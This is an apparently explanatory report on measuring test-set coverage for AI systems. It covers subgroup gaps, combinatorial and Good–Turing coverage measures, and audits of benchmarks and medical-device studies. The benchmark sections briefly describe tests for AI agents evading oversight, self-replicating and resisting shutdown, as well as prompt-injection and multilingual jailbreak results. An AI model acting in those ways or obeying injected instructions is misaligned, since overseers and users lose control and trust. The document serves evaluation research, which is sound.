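The denominator is the sum of the same product over all groups. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Suppose also that 0.1% of group A and 0.3% of group B live in a certain neighbourhood. The chance that a resident with that surname belongs to A is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.12), or 33%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is untrue if relatives live near one another.

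Wrong guesses mix the groups. Say the invented model catches 95% of urgent messages from the ethnic majority and 75% from a minority. If 30% of the messages attributed to the minority really come from the majority, measured sensitivity for the minority is

$$0.7 \times 75\% + 0.3 \times 95\% = 81\%$$

If 3% of the messages attributed to the majority come from the minority, the majority's figure falls to 94.4%, and the measured gap is 13 points when the real gap is 20.

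This calculation assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors. When they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) compared inferred race with the race North Carolina voters had reported, using car insurance prices for each postcode. The errors in inferred race varied with a neighbourhood's racial mix and wealth, and using inferred race made some measured price gaps smaller and others larger. Inferring race also raises legal and privacy questions because it assigns people a race without asking them. When US regulators used inferred race in cases against car lenders from 2013, critics doubted that the method was sound enough to support penalties.

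Annotation, in which a person or program labels each case from its content, works well for attributes visible in that content, such as language or script. It is less reliable when the label takes judgement. In a study by Daepp and Slaughter, two reviewers sorted Copilot conversations by purpose and agreed on only 69.8% of them. Some attributes, such as sexual orientation, are not visible at all, so an annotator would have to guess from stereotypes. Annotators may also have to read private messages.

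### Whether to collect sensitive attributes

The main argument for collecting attributes such as ethnicity is that without them nobody can measure how well a model serves each group. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that leaving them out does not make a model fair. The model can still treat groups differently because of other information that correlates with those attributes.

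The argument against collecting such data is that they can do harm if they leak or if someone uses them for another purpose. Bergman and colleagues add that recording some traits puts people at risk, and that a community may not want to be represented in a dataset. For a group that faces persecution, the risk could outweigh any benefit from a better test.

For most services the conflict is less severe than it seems, because they need the attribute only for the cases they test. The invented service could ask a sample of patients for their consent, keep their answers separate from their medical records and the model, and delete them after a set time. Some researchers propose that a trusted third party hold such data, although *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that access remains difficult in practice.

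## Measuring how much of the list is covered

Once a team has a list of categories, it can count the test cases in each. Suppose that the invented health service's 2,000 test messages break down by language, age and channel as follows, with transcribed phone messages now taking the place of the website:

| | Under 65, app | Under 65, phone | 65 and over, app | 65 and over, phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
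| English | 900 | 400 | 120 | 200 | 1,620 |
| Spanish | 180 | 110 | 12 | 48 | 350 |
| Vietnamese | 24 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,104 | 516 | 132 | 248 | 2,000 |

This test looks fairly complete when each attribute is counted separately, but it has few or no messages for some combinations of attributes. Vietnamese, the smallest category, has 30 messages, and 380 messages come from people aged 65 and over. No messages come from older Vietnamese speakers, and only 12 come from older Spanish speakers using the app.

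### Finding the uncovered patterns

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, give a systematic way to find such gaps. They call any combination of attribute values a pattern. A pattern may leave some attributes open, so "Spanish, 65 and over" includes messages from both channels. A pattern is uncovered if it has fewer cases than a chosen minimum. For the minimum, they mention a rule of thumb of about 30 cases and advice that survey designers include 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup.

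With a minimum of 30 cases, the table has eight uncovered patterns, but some are redundant. Adding a condition to a pattern never increases its number of cases, so if "Vietnamese, app" is uncovered, "Vietnamese, under 65, app" must be too. Asudeh and colleagues therefore list only the maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered whichever condition is removed. The table has four: Vietnamese speakers aged 65 and over (no messages), Vietnamese by app (24), Vietnamese by phone (6), and Spanish speakers aged 65 and over using the app (12).

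The Spanish gap is the easiest to miss because every pair of its attributes has enough cases. There are 60 messages from older Spanish speakers, 192 in Spanish from the app, and 132 from older people using the app. The gap appears only in a count of all three attributes together.

The minimum should apply to the cases the metric uses. Sensitivity depends only on urgent messages, and if a tenth of the messages in each cell are urgent, the 30 Vietnamese messages include only about three. Even if the model flagged all three, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 63%. A pattern needs about 300 messages to include 30 urgent ones. Only two of the twelve cells are that large, both for English speakers under 65, and Vietnamese as a whole has fewer than 300 messages. Even 30 urgent messages would give an imprecise estimate. If the model flagged 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its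 sensitivity would run from about 74% to 97%.

### Why the search is hard

For a table this small, a person can find the gaps by eye. Each attribute in a pattern can take any of its values or stay open, so there are (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 36 patterns. With 13 yes/no attributes, there are 3<sup>13</sup> patterns, or about 1.6 million. When Asudeh and colleagues tried counting the cases for every pattern in their datasets, the program never finished within the time limit.

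They propose three faster algorithms, all based on the fact that adding conditions to a pattern never increases the number of matching cases. The first starts with the most general patterns and adds conditions, stopping wherever it finds a gap. In the invented table, it would find no older Vietnamese speakers, so it would not need to check the two channels separately. The second starts with the individual cells and merges them, which works well when there are few gaps. The third adds conditions until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then removes conditions until it reaches a maximal uncovered pattern. It can then skip every pattern that is more general or more specific than that one.

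No algorithm can always find every gap quickly, because the list of gaps may be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this using an artificial dataset with as many cases as yes/no attributes, where each case has a single "yes", always for a different attribute. With 20 cases, 20 attributes and a minimum of 11 matching cases for a pattern to count as covered, there are 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns, and the number grows exponentially as the dataset gets larger.

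Real data can also produce long lists. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns with the minimum set at 50. Most had five or six conditions, fewer than 40 had two, and one had a single condition. A team can start with the shortest patterns, since these usually describe the largest gaps.

Someone who knows the setting also has to remove combinations that cannot occur, but a rule that is too broad can hide a real gap. For example, in one of their datasets, Asudeh and colleagues ruled out anyone under 20 who was not single, although some people marry at 18 or 19.

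That dataset, COMPAS, has records of 6,889 people whom US courts had assessed for their risk of reoffending. Each value of sex, age, race and marital status, taken alone, had at least 10 people, but the dataset had 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them with only two conditions. One of those 19 was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had two of them, and both had offended more than once.

To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers trained a simple model on the COMPAS records, leaving out all Hispanic women. The model was right for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in the test, compared with 76% of people overall. Its accuracy for Hispanic women improved as the researchers added them to the training data, up to 80, though the gains were smaller after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. With only 20 Hispanic women in the test, each one changes the group's accuracy by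 five percentage points. The experiment also concerns how many cases a model needs for training, and a test may need quite a different number.

### Filling several gaps at once

One new message can count towards several patterns. If the invented service collected messages separately for each of its four gaps, it would need 30 + 6 + 24 + 18 = 78 messages. But 30 messages from older Vietnamese speakers, 6 by app and 24 by phone, would fill all three Vietnamese gaps. The fourth gap needs another 18, so 48 messages would be enough. Finding the smallest set of new cases is another problem with no known fast solution in general. Asudeh and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly choosing the combination that fills the most remaining gaps.

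Filling these gaps would leave narrower ones. The service would have 30 Vietnamese messages for each age band and each channel, but only 6 or 24 for each combination of age band and channel. Bringing all twelve cells in the original table up to 30 would take 108 new messages.

### Reducing coverage to one figure

A team that wants to compare test sets, or to track one over time, may prefer a single figure to a list of gaps. Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, is the share of all valid combinations of $t$ attribute values that appear in a dataset. If $D^t$ is the set of combinations in the data and $U^t$ is the set of valid ones, then

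$$CC^t = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

The invented table has 16 possible pairs of values: six of language and age, six of language and channel, and four of age and channel. Only older Vietnamese speakers are missing, so pairwise coverage ($t = 2$) is 15/16, or 94%. Coverage of single values is 100%. Coverage of triples is 10/12, or 83%, because two of the twelve cells are empty. A coverage figure therefore means little without the value of $t$ and the list of attributes.

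Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that one appearance is too few to count a combination as covered for AI models, which learn from how often combinations occur in their training data. One appearance makes sense as the threshold for ordinary software, where a fault often occurs every time its combination does. A test of an AI model also needs more than one appearance, because the model can get one Vietnamese phone message right and the next one wrong. If a combination needs 30 messages to count as covered, the invented service's coverage falls to 13/16 (81%) for pairs and 7/12 (58%) for triples.

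A strict minimum treats 29 cases the same as none. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, use a graded score for the training data of self-driving cars. A driving scene that occurs $c$ times, when the desired number is $n$, scores

$$\frac{\min(n, c)}{n}$$

They then lower the score for complicated scenes because they assume a model needs more training on them. Without that adjustment, the 12 messages from older Spanish speakers using the app would score 0.4, and the average over the invented table's twelve cells would be 70%. The same test set's coverage of triples is therefore 83%, 70% or 58%, depending on how it is calculated.

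A further choice is what to compare the test with. Combinatorial coverage compares it with every valid combination of the listed values, so someone has to decide which are valid. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets directly. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. With $A$ as the messages in use and $B$ as the test messages, it is

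$$SDCC^t(A, B) = \frac{|A^t \setminus B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

Zero is the best score here, unlike in combinatorial coverage. If a month of real messages includes all 16 pairs, one of them is missing from the test and the score is 1/16, or 6%. If some people under 65 also start using the app in Arabic, that adds two pairs, Arabic with "under 65" and Arabic with "app", so 3 of 18 are missing and the score rises to 17%. Combinatorial coverage based on the old list would still be 94%, because that list doesn't include Arabic.

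### Whether coverage predicts errors

These measures would be more useful if models made more errors on uncovered cases. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, studied this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a model on 9,000 upright images and tested it on images they had rotated by various angles.

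They described each image by four attributes: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and a "region". To assign the regions, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, and divided the results into 25 groups. The four attributes gave each image six pairs of values. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its pairs never appeared in the upright images. "Covered" here means that the pairs were in the training data, not in the test as in a coverage audit.

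| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

Accuracy was much lower for uncovered images at every angle, so new combinations were a useful warning. But few images were uncovered at small angles, and more than nine in ten of the errors at 15 and 30 degrees were on covered images. At 45 degrees, the model got about half of the covered images wrong, even though they had only familiar pairs of values.

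Critics had already questioned whether coverage is related to errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) criticized measures that count the combinations of activity a test produces inside a neural network. They argued that nearly all such combinations come from artificial inputs. Tests designed for high coverage may therefore find faults because they search for inputs that trick the model, not because of their coverage. In early experiments with natural inputs, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors.

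Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage avoids the problem by comparing one set of natural inputs with another. They also say their results refute the claim of no correlation. As the rotation angle increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, while the share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 4% to 28%.

This reply is weaker than it seems because Li and colleagues were criticising measures of activity inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured attributes of the images, so they could both be right. The correlation also depends on the direction of the comparison. A team worried about new inputs would want to know what share of the pairs in the rotated images were missing from the upright ones. That share stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. It was 5% at 30 degrees, where accuracy was 75%, and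 7% at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20%.

The result depends even more on one attribute, the region. Cody and colleagues report that without it, coverage and error were not correlated. Rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or its density, so they added the region as an attribute that rotation would affect. They could do this because they knew how the two sets of images differed. A health service usually doesn't know in advance how next year's messages will differ, and a count by language, age and channel would miss a change in, say, how people describe pain.

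Later work supports this caution. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, note that the usefulness of coverage measures varies greatly between datasets. They tried to reduce this variation by using algorithms to learn better attributes from the data. Over six datasets and three values of $t$, the best learned attributes separated correct from incorrect answers more clearly than the original attributes in 10 of 18 comparisons, about equally in 5 and less clearly in 3. But the algorithms learned from all the data, including the correct answers for the test cases, which a team predicting errors on new inputs would not have. Set size may also explain part of the separation, because wrong answers are usually the smaller set, and a small set has fewer combinations whatever is in it.

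Combinations of changes can cause failures that single changes do not. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about photographs, after degrading the photograph, adding errors to the text of the question, or both. They used five kinds of change to the photograph and five to the text, each at four strengths, which gave 400 possible combinations. Two models from the Qwen family got some questions right in all 40 versions where only the photograph or only the text had changed, but got more than a quarter of those questions wrong in at least one combined version.

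Full pairwise coverage was an inefficient way to find these failures. A set of 25 combined versions can include every pair of values, but on average such sets revealed only 53% to 57% of the questions that had a failure. Testing the strongest changes first revealed 65% to 68% with the same number of versions. Testing in an order based on where other models had failed revealed about 80%. Wan and Wang conclude that covering pairs and finding failures are "distinct objectives". The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. A coverage count is good for finding categories that a test left out, but a team with records of past failures should also use them to choose new cases.

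### Weighting gaps by use

The measures so far weight every combination equally, though some are far more common in use than others. Suppose the invented service's logs show that 6% of its messages are in Vietnamese and 1% come from older Spanish speakers using the app. With a minimum of 30, all four Vietnamese cells are under-covered, and so is the Spanish one. These five cells make up 42% of the total but only 7% of the traffic, or about 700 messages a month. The team must count each message only once, because a message from an older Vietnamese speaker using the app belongs to two of the uncovered patterns.

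The weights have to come from real traffic. The same five cells hold only 42 of the 2,000 test messages, so weighting by the test set would put the gap at 2.1% instead of 7%. The test set has too few Vietnamese messages, which causes the gap and also makes these weights underestimate it.

An under-covered share of 7% helps the service judge how uncertain its overall performance is, but it is much less useful to a Vietnamese speaker, whose messages all fall in under-covered cells. The share also depends on the minimum set for each cell. If each cell needed about 30 urgent messages, ten of the twelve would fall short, and the under-covered share would include every message in Spanish or from an older person.

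### Estimating the share of unseen categories

Logs can provide weights only for categories that already appear in them. Statisticians can estimate the share of future traffic that will belong to new categories by taking a random sample and dividing the number of categories that occur exactly once by the sample size. Suppose the invented service randomly samples 1,000 messages, no more than one from each patient, and a nurse notes the main complaint in each. If 40 complaints occur exactly once, the estimated share of messages with a complaint that is not in the sample is 40/1,000, or 4%.

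One way to see why this works is to remove each message in turn and check whether its complaint still appears in the rest of the sample. For 40 of the 1,000 messages it does not, because the complaint occurred only once. The next message to arrive should therefore raise a complaint not yet in the sample about 4% of the time.

According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, the idea is largely due to Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is now known as Good–Turing estimation. More generally, if $N_r$ is the number of categories that occur exactly $r$ times in a sample of $n$, the estimated share of all traffic in those categories is

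$$T_r = \frac{(r+1)\,N_{r+1}}{n}$$

Setting $r$ to 0 gives $N_1/n$, the estimated share of traffic in unseen categories. If 15 types of complaint each occur exactly twice in the sample, the types that occur once make up an estimated 2 × 15/1,000, or 3%, of all traffic. They make up a larger share of the sample, 4%, because some of them are rarer than one in 1,000 and appeared by chance.

Chang and colleagues compare several confidence intervals for such estimates. The standard one for the unseen share is

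$$\frac{N_1}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}}{n}$$

at the 95% level, which here runs from 2.4% to 5.6%. If no complaint occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but another of their intervals still gives an upper limit of about $3.7/n$, or 0.37% for 1,000 messages. This resembles the rule of three, with a slightly larger number because the interval is two-sided.

When the method's assumptions hold, its estimate is close to the true unseen share. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) shows this in simulations with 100 categories, both when all categories were equally common and when some were much rarer than others.

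The formula's main assumption is that the sample is random, but test sets often are not. In the invented table, no cell has exactly one message, so the estimated share of traffic in empty cells is zero, with an upper limit of 0.18%. But older Vietnamese speakers could easily send 1% of the service's messages. The formula fails here because the developers did not draw their test messages at random from this traffic. A team should therefore apply it to a random sample of recent messages. Even then, the result does not cover people who do not use the service, and it does not show which categories make up the unseen share.

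### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, combine traffic weighting with Good–Turing estimation. They define blind-spot mass as the share of traffic in categories that have fewer than $\tau$ cases in the data:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

Here $P(x)$ is a category's share of traffic and $N_n(x)$ is its number of cases in a sample of $n$. The last term is 1 if the category has fewer cases than the minimum and 0 otherwise. With a minimum of 1, blind-spot mass is the unseen share. With a minimum of 30 and the traffic figures above, it is 7% for the invented service. Pal and colleagues also suggest multiplying each category's share by a weight for the harm an error would do. In their example for wearable sensors, a fall has five times the weight of walking.

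Pal and colleagues calculated blind-spot mass for motion data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. For the sensor data, a category was a combination of activity, sensor angle and intensity of movement. For the admissions, it was the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With a minimum of five cases per category, blind-spot mass was about 95% in both datasets. They conclude that in many fields, most of the cases a model handles will fall into categories with little data.

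The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The result depends on how finely the data is divided, as the paper's own example shows, using recordings of two people from a public dataset. Dividing the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories, while adding angle and intensity gave 78 and a larger blind-spot mass. The figure would be 100% if every case had its own category and zero if all cases shared one. With 275 admissions and a detailed set of diagnosis codes, a high figure is almost certain. It means that only 14 of the admissions had a code that occurred at least five times. A model might treat many of those codes in the same way, in which case the rare ones would not be blind spots.

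Despite the paper's title, its results do not use Good–Turing estimation either. Pal and colleagues took each category's share of the sample as its share of traffic, which assumes that unseen categories have no traffic. This probably makes little difference when the minimum is five, because the Good–Turing formulas would add only the categories that occur exactly five times. But it makes the method useless when the minimum is one, because the calculated unseen share is then always zero.

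The paper also describes a "coverage-imposed" ceiling on accuracy, based on the same weighted average that gives the limits for groups missing from a test. That average alone does not impose a ceiling, because a model could do well on rare categories if they resemble common ones.

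## What published coverage audits have found

Researchers have also audited the coverage of published tests by taking a list of categories and looking for each one in popular benchmarks, journal articles or the documentation for products on sale. Most of these audits have found large gaps, but the apparent size of a gap depends on where the auditors searched and what they counted.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

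The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and an accompanying code of practice explains how to assess the risks. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and 9 "propensities", or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for these 22 categories in 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplied 59% of the questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%.

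A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with every category it tested. To check the labels, experts classified a sample of 597 questions themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The results included:

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
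|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Hacking | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
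| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column averages the shares within the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, with 115,700. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. Two other categories, collusion and conflict between AI systems, also had no questions.

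The figure for hallucination is high in large part because the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Most of the questions counted this way come from MMLU. Most of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing work with images or sound contain only text, such as a description of a diagram. Prandi and colleagues point out both problems and conclude that the real gaps are probably larger than their counts suggest.

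They also argue that the zeros would hold even with a fair amount of labelling error. The expert check is weak evidence for this, because a sample of 597 questions would usually include none from a category as rare as the one with 17 questions. The zeros are still believable, because exam questions are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

The audit's main limit is its choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues picked five that large developers commonly report, added a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam, and left out tests of purely technical skills such as coding and mathematics. Two of the six, BBQ and TruthfulQA, are specialised safety tests, but they focus on bias and false statements, not on dangerous capabilities. The audit did not include tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the researchers found in their own survey of developers'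 documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported results on them. It also did not include the confidential evaluations that outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research carry out for developers. The audit is therefore good evidence that popular benchmarks alone cannot show that a model meets the code, but not that nobody tests for self-replication.

### Safety tests for AI agents

Researchers have built tests for several of the categories that scored zero. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. For each benchmark, it records whether each of ten risk categories was a main target, partially covered or absent.

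Nine of the ten categories were a main target of at least three benchmarks. Risks from interactions between agents had the most benchmarks, with nine, some of which test for collusion. Six benchmarks target autonomy and control. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on self-replication, and others test whether agents avoid oversight or resist shutdown. Automated AI research is not on the list of ten risks, so the matrix cannot show whether tests for it exist.

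Robustness was the exception. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but none was designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded, or how an early mistake spreads through a long plan. Categories that look well covered also have gaps. For example, seven benchmarks target memory, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long history to save space, although this has already happened in real use.

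The tests are also narrower than the counts suggest. Li and colleagues found that 34 of the 40 run in a sandbox, an isolated and often simplified environment. Twenty-four measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

Two tests of the same risk can give opposite results. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on both. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacks succeeded almost every time in AgentDojo and never in the 50 InjecAgent cases. They think the AgentDojo result is real, because the models ranked similarly across most of its task areas. Whether or not it is, knowing only that a model was tested for prompt injection tells a reader little about how safe it is.

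One author assigned the marks. Three language models then reviewed the matrix and suggested no change to 99.1% of its cells. Because the models could see the existing marks, Li and colleagues do not treat this review as a substitute for a second person coding the benchmarks independently.

### Languages in safety tests

None of the 40 agent benchmarks systematically compares safety across languages. Research on chatbots has made more of these comparisons, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that English still dominates studies of benchmarks, training methods and attacks, even though the review excluded studies that covered only English.

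A long list of languages can also exaggerate how well a dataset covers each one. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources for French, Swahili and Hausa, chosen to represent languages with a lot of data, a moderate amount and little. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, which gave 25 entries, and filled in 31 fields for each, including who wrote the text, whether native speakers reviewed it and how easily others can get it. They did not count a new evaluation of someone else's prompts as a separate dataset, which left 20.

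The audit tracked six kinds of harm and found no native-language coverage of two of them, self-harm and sexual content, in either Hausa or Swahili. For the languages with less data, it often traced supposedly native text back to machine translation from English. One project used the same procedure for Hausa and Swahili, but the Swahili translations comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold while some of the Hausa ones failed it.

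The audit included only one language at each resource level, so it cannot separate the effect of scarce data from other differences between Hausa and French. The levels themselves are debatable, since two of the studies that Onuoha and colleagues reviewed class Swahili as low-resource because of its small share of web text. The audit also examined datasets, not models, and models might still give safe answers in a language with poor test data.

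Direct tests show differences between languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, using 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. The rate of safe answers varied by more than 17% across languages, and safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

That second figure may sound worse than it is if agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages. Even if the verdict in each language independently matched a common answer 84% of the time, all 12 would match it only about 12% of the time.

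Some disagreement may also come from the language model that many of these studies use to judge whether an answer is safe, since it may be less reliable in some languages than in others. For this reason, human annotators checked the judge model's verdicts in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise in ten languages. The exercise covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It too left out self-harm and sexual content.

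Models can improve on existing tests and stay weak elsewhere. Onuoha and colleagues cite a study in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. In a 2026 replication, single translated prompts had largely stopped working, but longer conversations in low-resource languages still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. They attribute this difference to developers fixing the weakness that was easy to benchmark. This is plausible, but the rates alone do not prove a language gap, because long conversations may also get around safeguards in English.

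### Social impacts

Developers and outside researchers tend to test different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports published by developers at model release with 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It looked for seven categories of evaluation: bias, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.

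Each report was scored from 0 to 3 in each category: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and third parties' reports averaged 2.62. The gap was widest for differences in performance between groups, the category closest to subgroup testing.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside evaluations in each category, so the papers they found nearly always had something to report. A developer's report got a zero for every category it left out. The scores are therefore better evidence that developers publish little than that outsiders are thorough.

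Outside evaluations also focus mostly on North American developers, whose models were the subject of 227 of the 290 evaluations of performance differences in a breakdown by region. Outsiders cannot measure some things, such as who labelled the training data and on what terms, because only the developer knows. Just 12% of developers' reports mentioned this kind of labour, and there was almost no outside reporting on it.

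Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. Meta's reports on Llama 1 and Llama 2 scored 3 for bias, and its report on Llama 4 scored 1. One developer, interviewed anonymously, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. The averages vary widely between quarters, though. Across all categories, developers averaged 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 in the third, when only 11 models came out.

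The scores measure only how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of an unsound evaluation or poor model performance could score 3.

### Medical devices

Audits of medical AI usually count studies or products. The review of 545 radiology studies by Walston and colleagues also has separate counts for each attribute:

| Attribute | Gave patient numbers by group | Gave performance by group | Gave both |
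|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The relevant total for sex is 453 studies, because the other 92 examined organs such as the breast or prostate. Twenty-seven studies reported performance by age but not the number of patients in each age group, so readers cannot judge how precise those results are.

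The review found no clear trend over time in how often studies reported performance by subgroup, though reporting may have improved somewhat. The odds that a study reported it rose by an estimated 4% with each publication year (95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise). The review did not detect a difference between studies sponsored by manufacturers and the rest. One author did the searching and data extraction, so some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

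Reviews of devices authorised in the United States rely on the FDA's published summaries. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of those 505, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. These figures may include studies that only described the patients in each group, because the researchers say they recorded patients' baseline characteristics by sex and age.

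*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The device summaries gave patients' sex for 43.5% of devices and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. According to the abstract, 15.5% "provided demographic data", but this overstates the gap because 45.8% reported sex, race or ethnicity.

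This is some progress, since an earlier review that Almarie and colleagues cite found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6% of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. But the improvement is in reporting who was in the test, not how well the device worked for them. In the radiology studies, too, reporting of patient numbers by group became slightly more common over time, with no clear change in reporting of performance.

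Improvements in demographic reporting can also reverse. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers 90 eye studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The share reporting race rose from 11% in 2020 to 72% in 2021, then fell to 18% in 2022 and recovered only to 31% in 2023.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity in Japanese package inserts, the official product information that doctors are likely to consult first. Sixteen of the 20 inserts gave only the number of cases. Yet 11 of the 12 inserts for products also tested with doctors using them described how experienced the doctors were. The review did not cover journal articles or manufacturers' other documents, which may contain some of the missing results.

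Better reporting would have helped little where the tests were very small. One product for finding lung nodules was tested on 36 cases, with 28 abnormal images. If half of the abnormal images came from women and the software detected 11 of those 14, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in women would run from about 52% to 92%.

### Counting questions, studies or products

The same evidence can make a gap look large or small:

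| What the audit looked for | Counted one way | Counted another way |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use of capabilities (Prandi and colleagues) | 1% of all questions | 12% of a benchmark's questions, on average |
| Discriminatory bias (Prandi and colleagues) | 29% of all questions | 17% of a benchmark's questions, on average |
| Robustness of agents (Li and colleagues) | Main target of 0 of 40 benchmarks | Partly covered by 7 of 40 |
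| Patient numbers and performance by subgroup (Walston and colleagues) | 14% of studies | 21% of products |
| Information on sex subgroups (Windecker and colleagues) | 29% of devices with a clinical study | 16% of all devices |

Averaging across benchmarks can make a category look widely tested when it is not. Questions on harmful use average 12% across six benchmarks, but nearly all of them come from Humanity's Last Exam, where their 74% share is enough to produce that average by itself. The average for bias also comes almost entirely from one benchmark, BBQ.

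Measuring coverage by the number of questions gives more weight to topics on which questions are easy to write. If Prandi and colleagues had added RepliBench's 86 tasks to their collection, self-replication would have made up 0.04% of the items but been the main subject of one in seven benchmarks (14%). The 0.04% figure would be especially misleading because a task in which an agent tries to copy itself reveals far more about this risk than thousands of exam questions.

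Counting studies gives more weight to products that researchers often study. In the radiology review, Lunit Insight CXR had 34 studies, while 135 of the 252 products had only one. A hospital choosing software would probably learn more from the count of products, but its criterion is lenient. A product meets it if a single study gives patient numbers and performance by sex, even if no study gives them by age or race. Lunit's product meets it although 18 of its 34 studies gave no subgroup performance.

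The choice of denominator matters just as much. Windecker and colleagues calculated their 29% from the 505 devices with a reported clinical study. The other 398 either had no such study or had no information on whether one was done, so patients have even less evidence about them.

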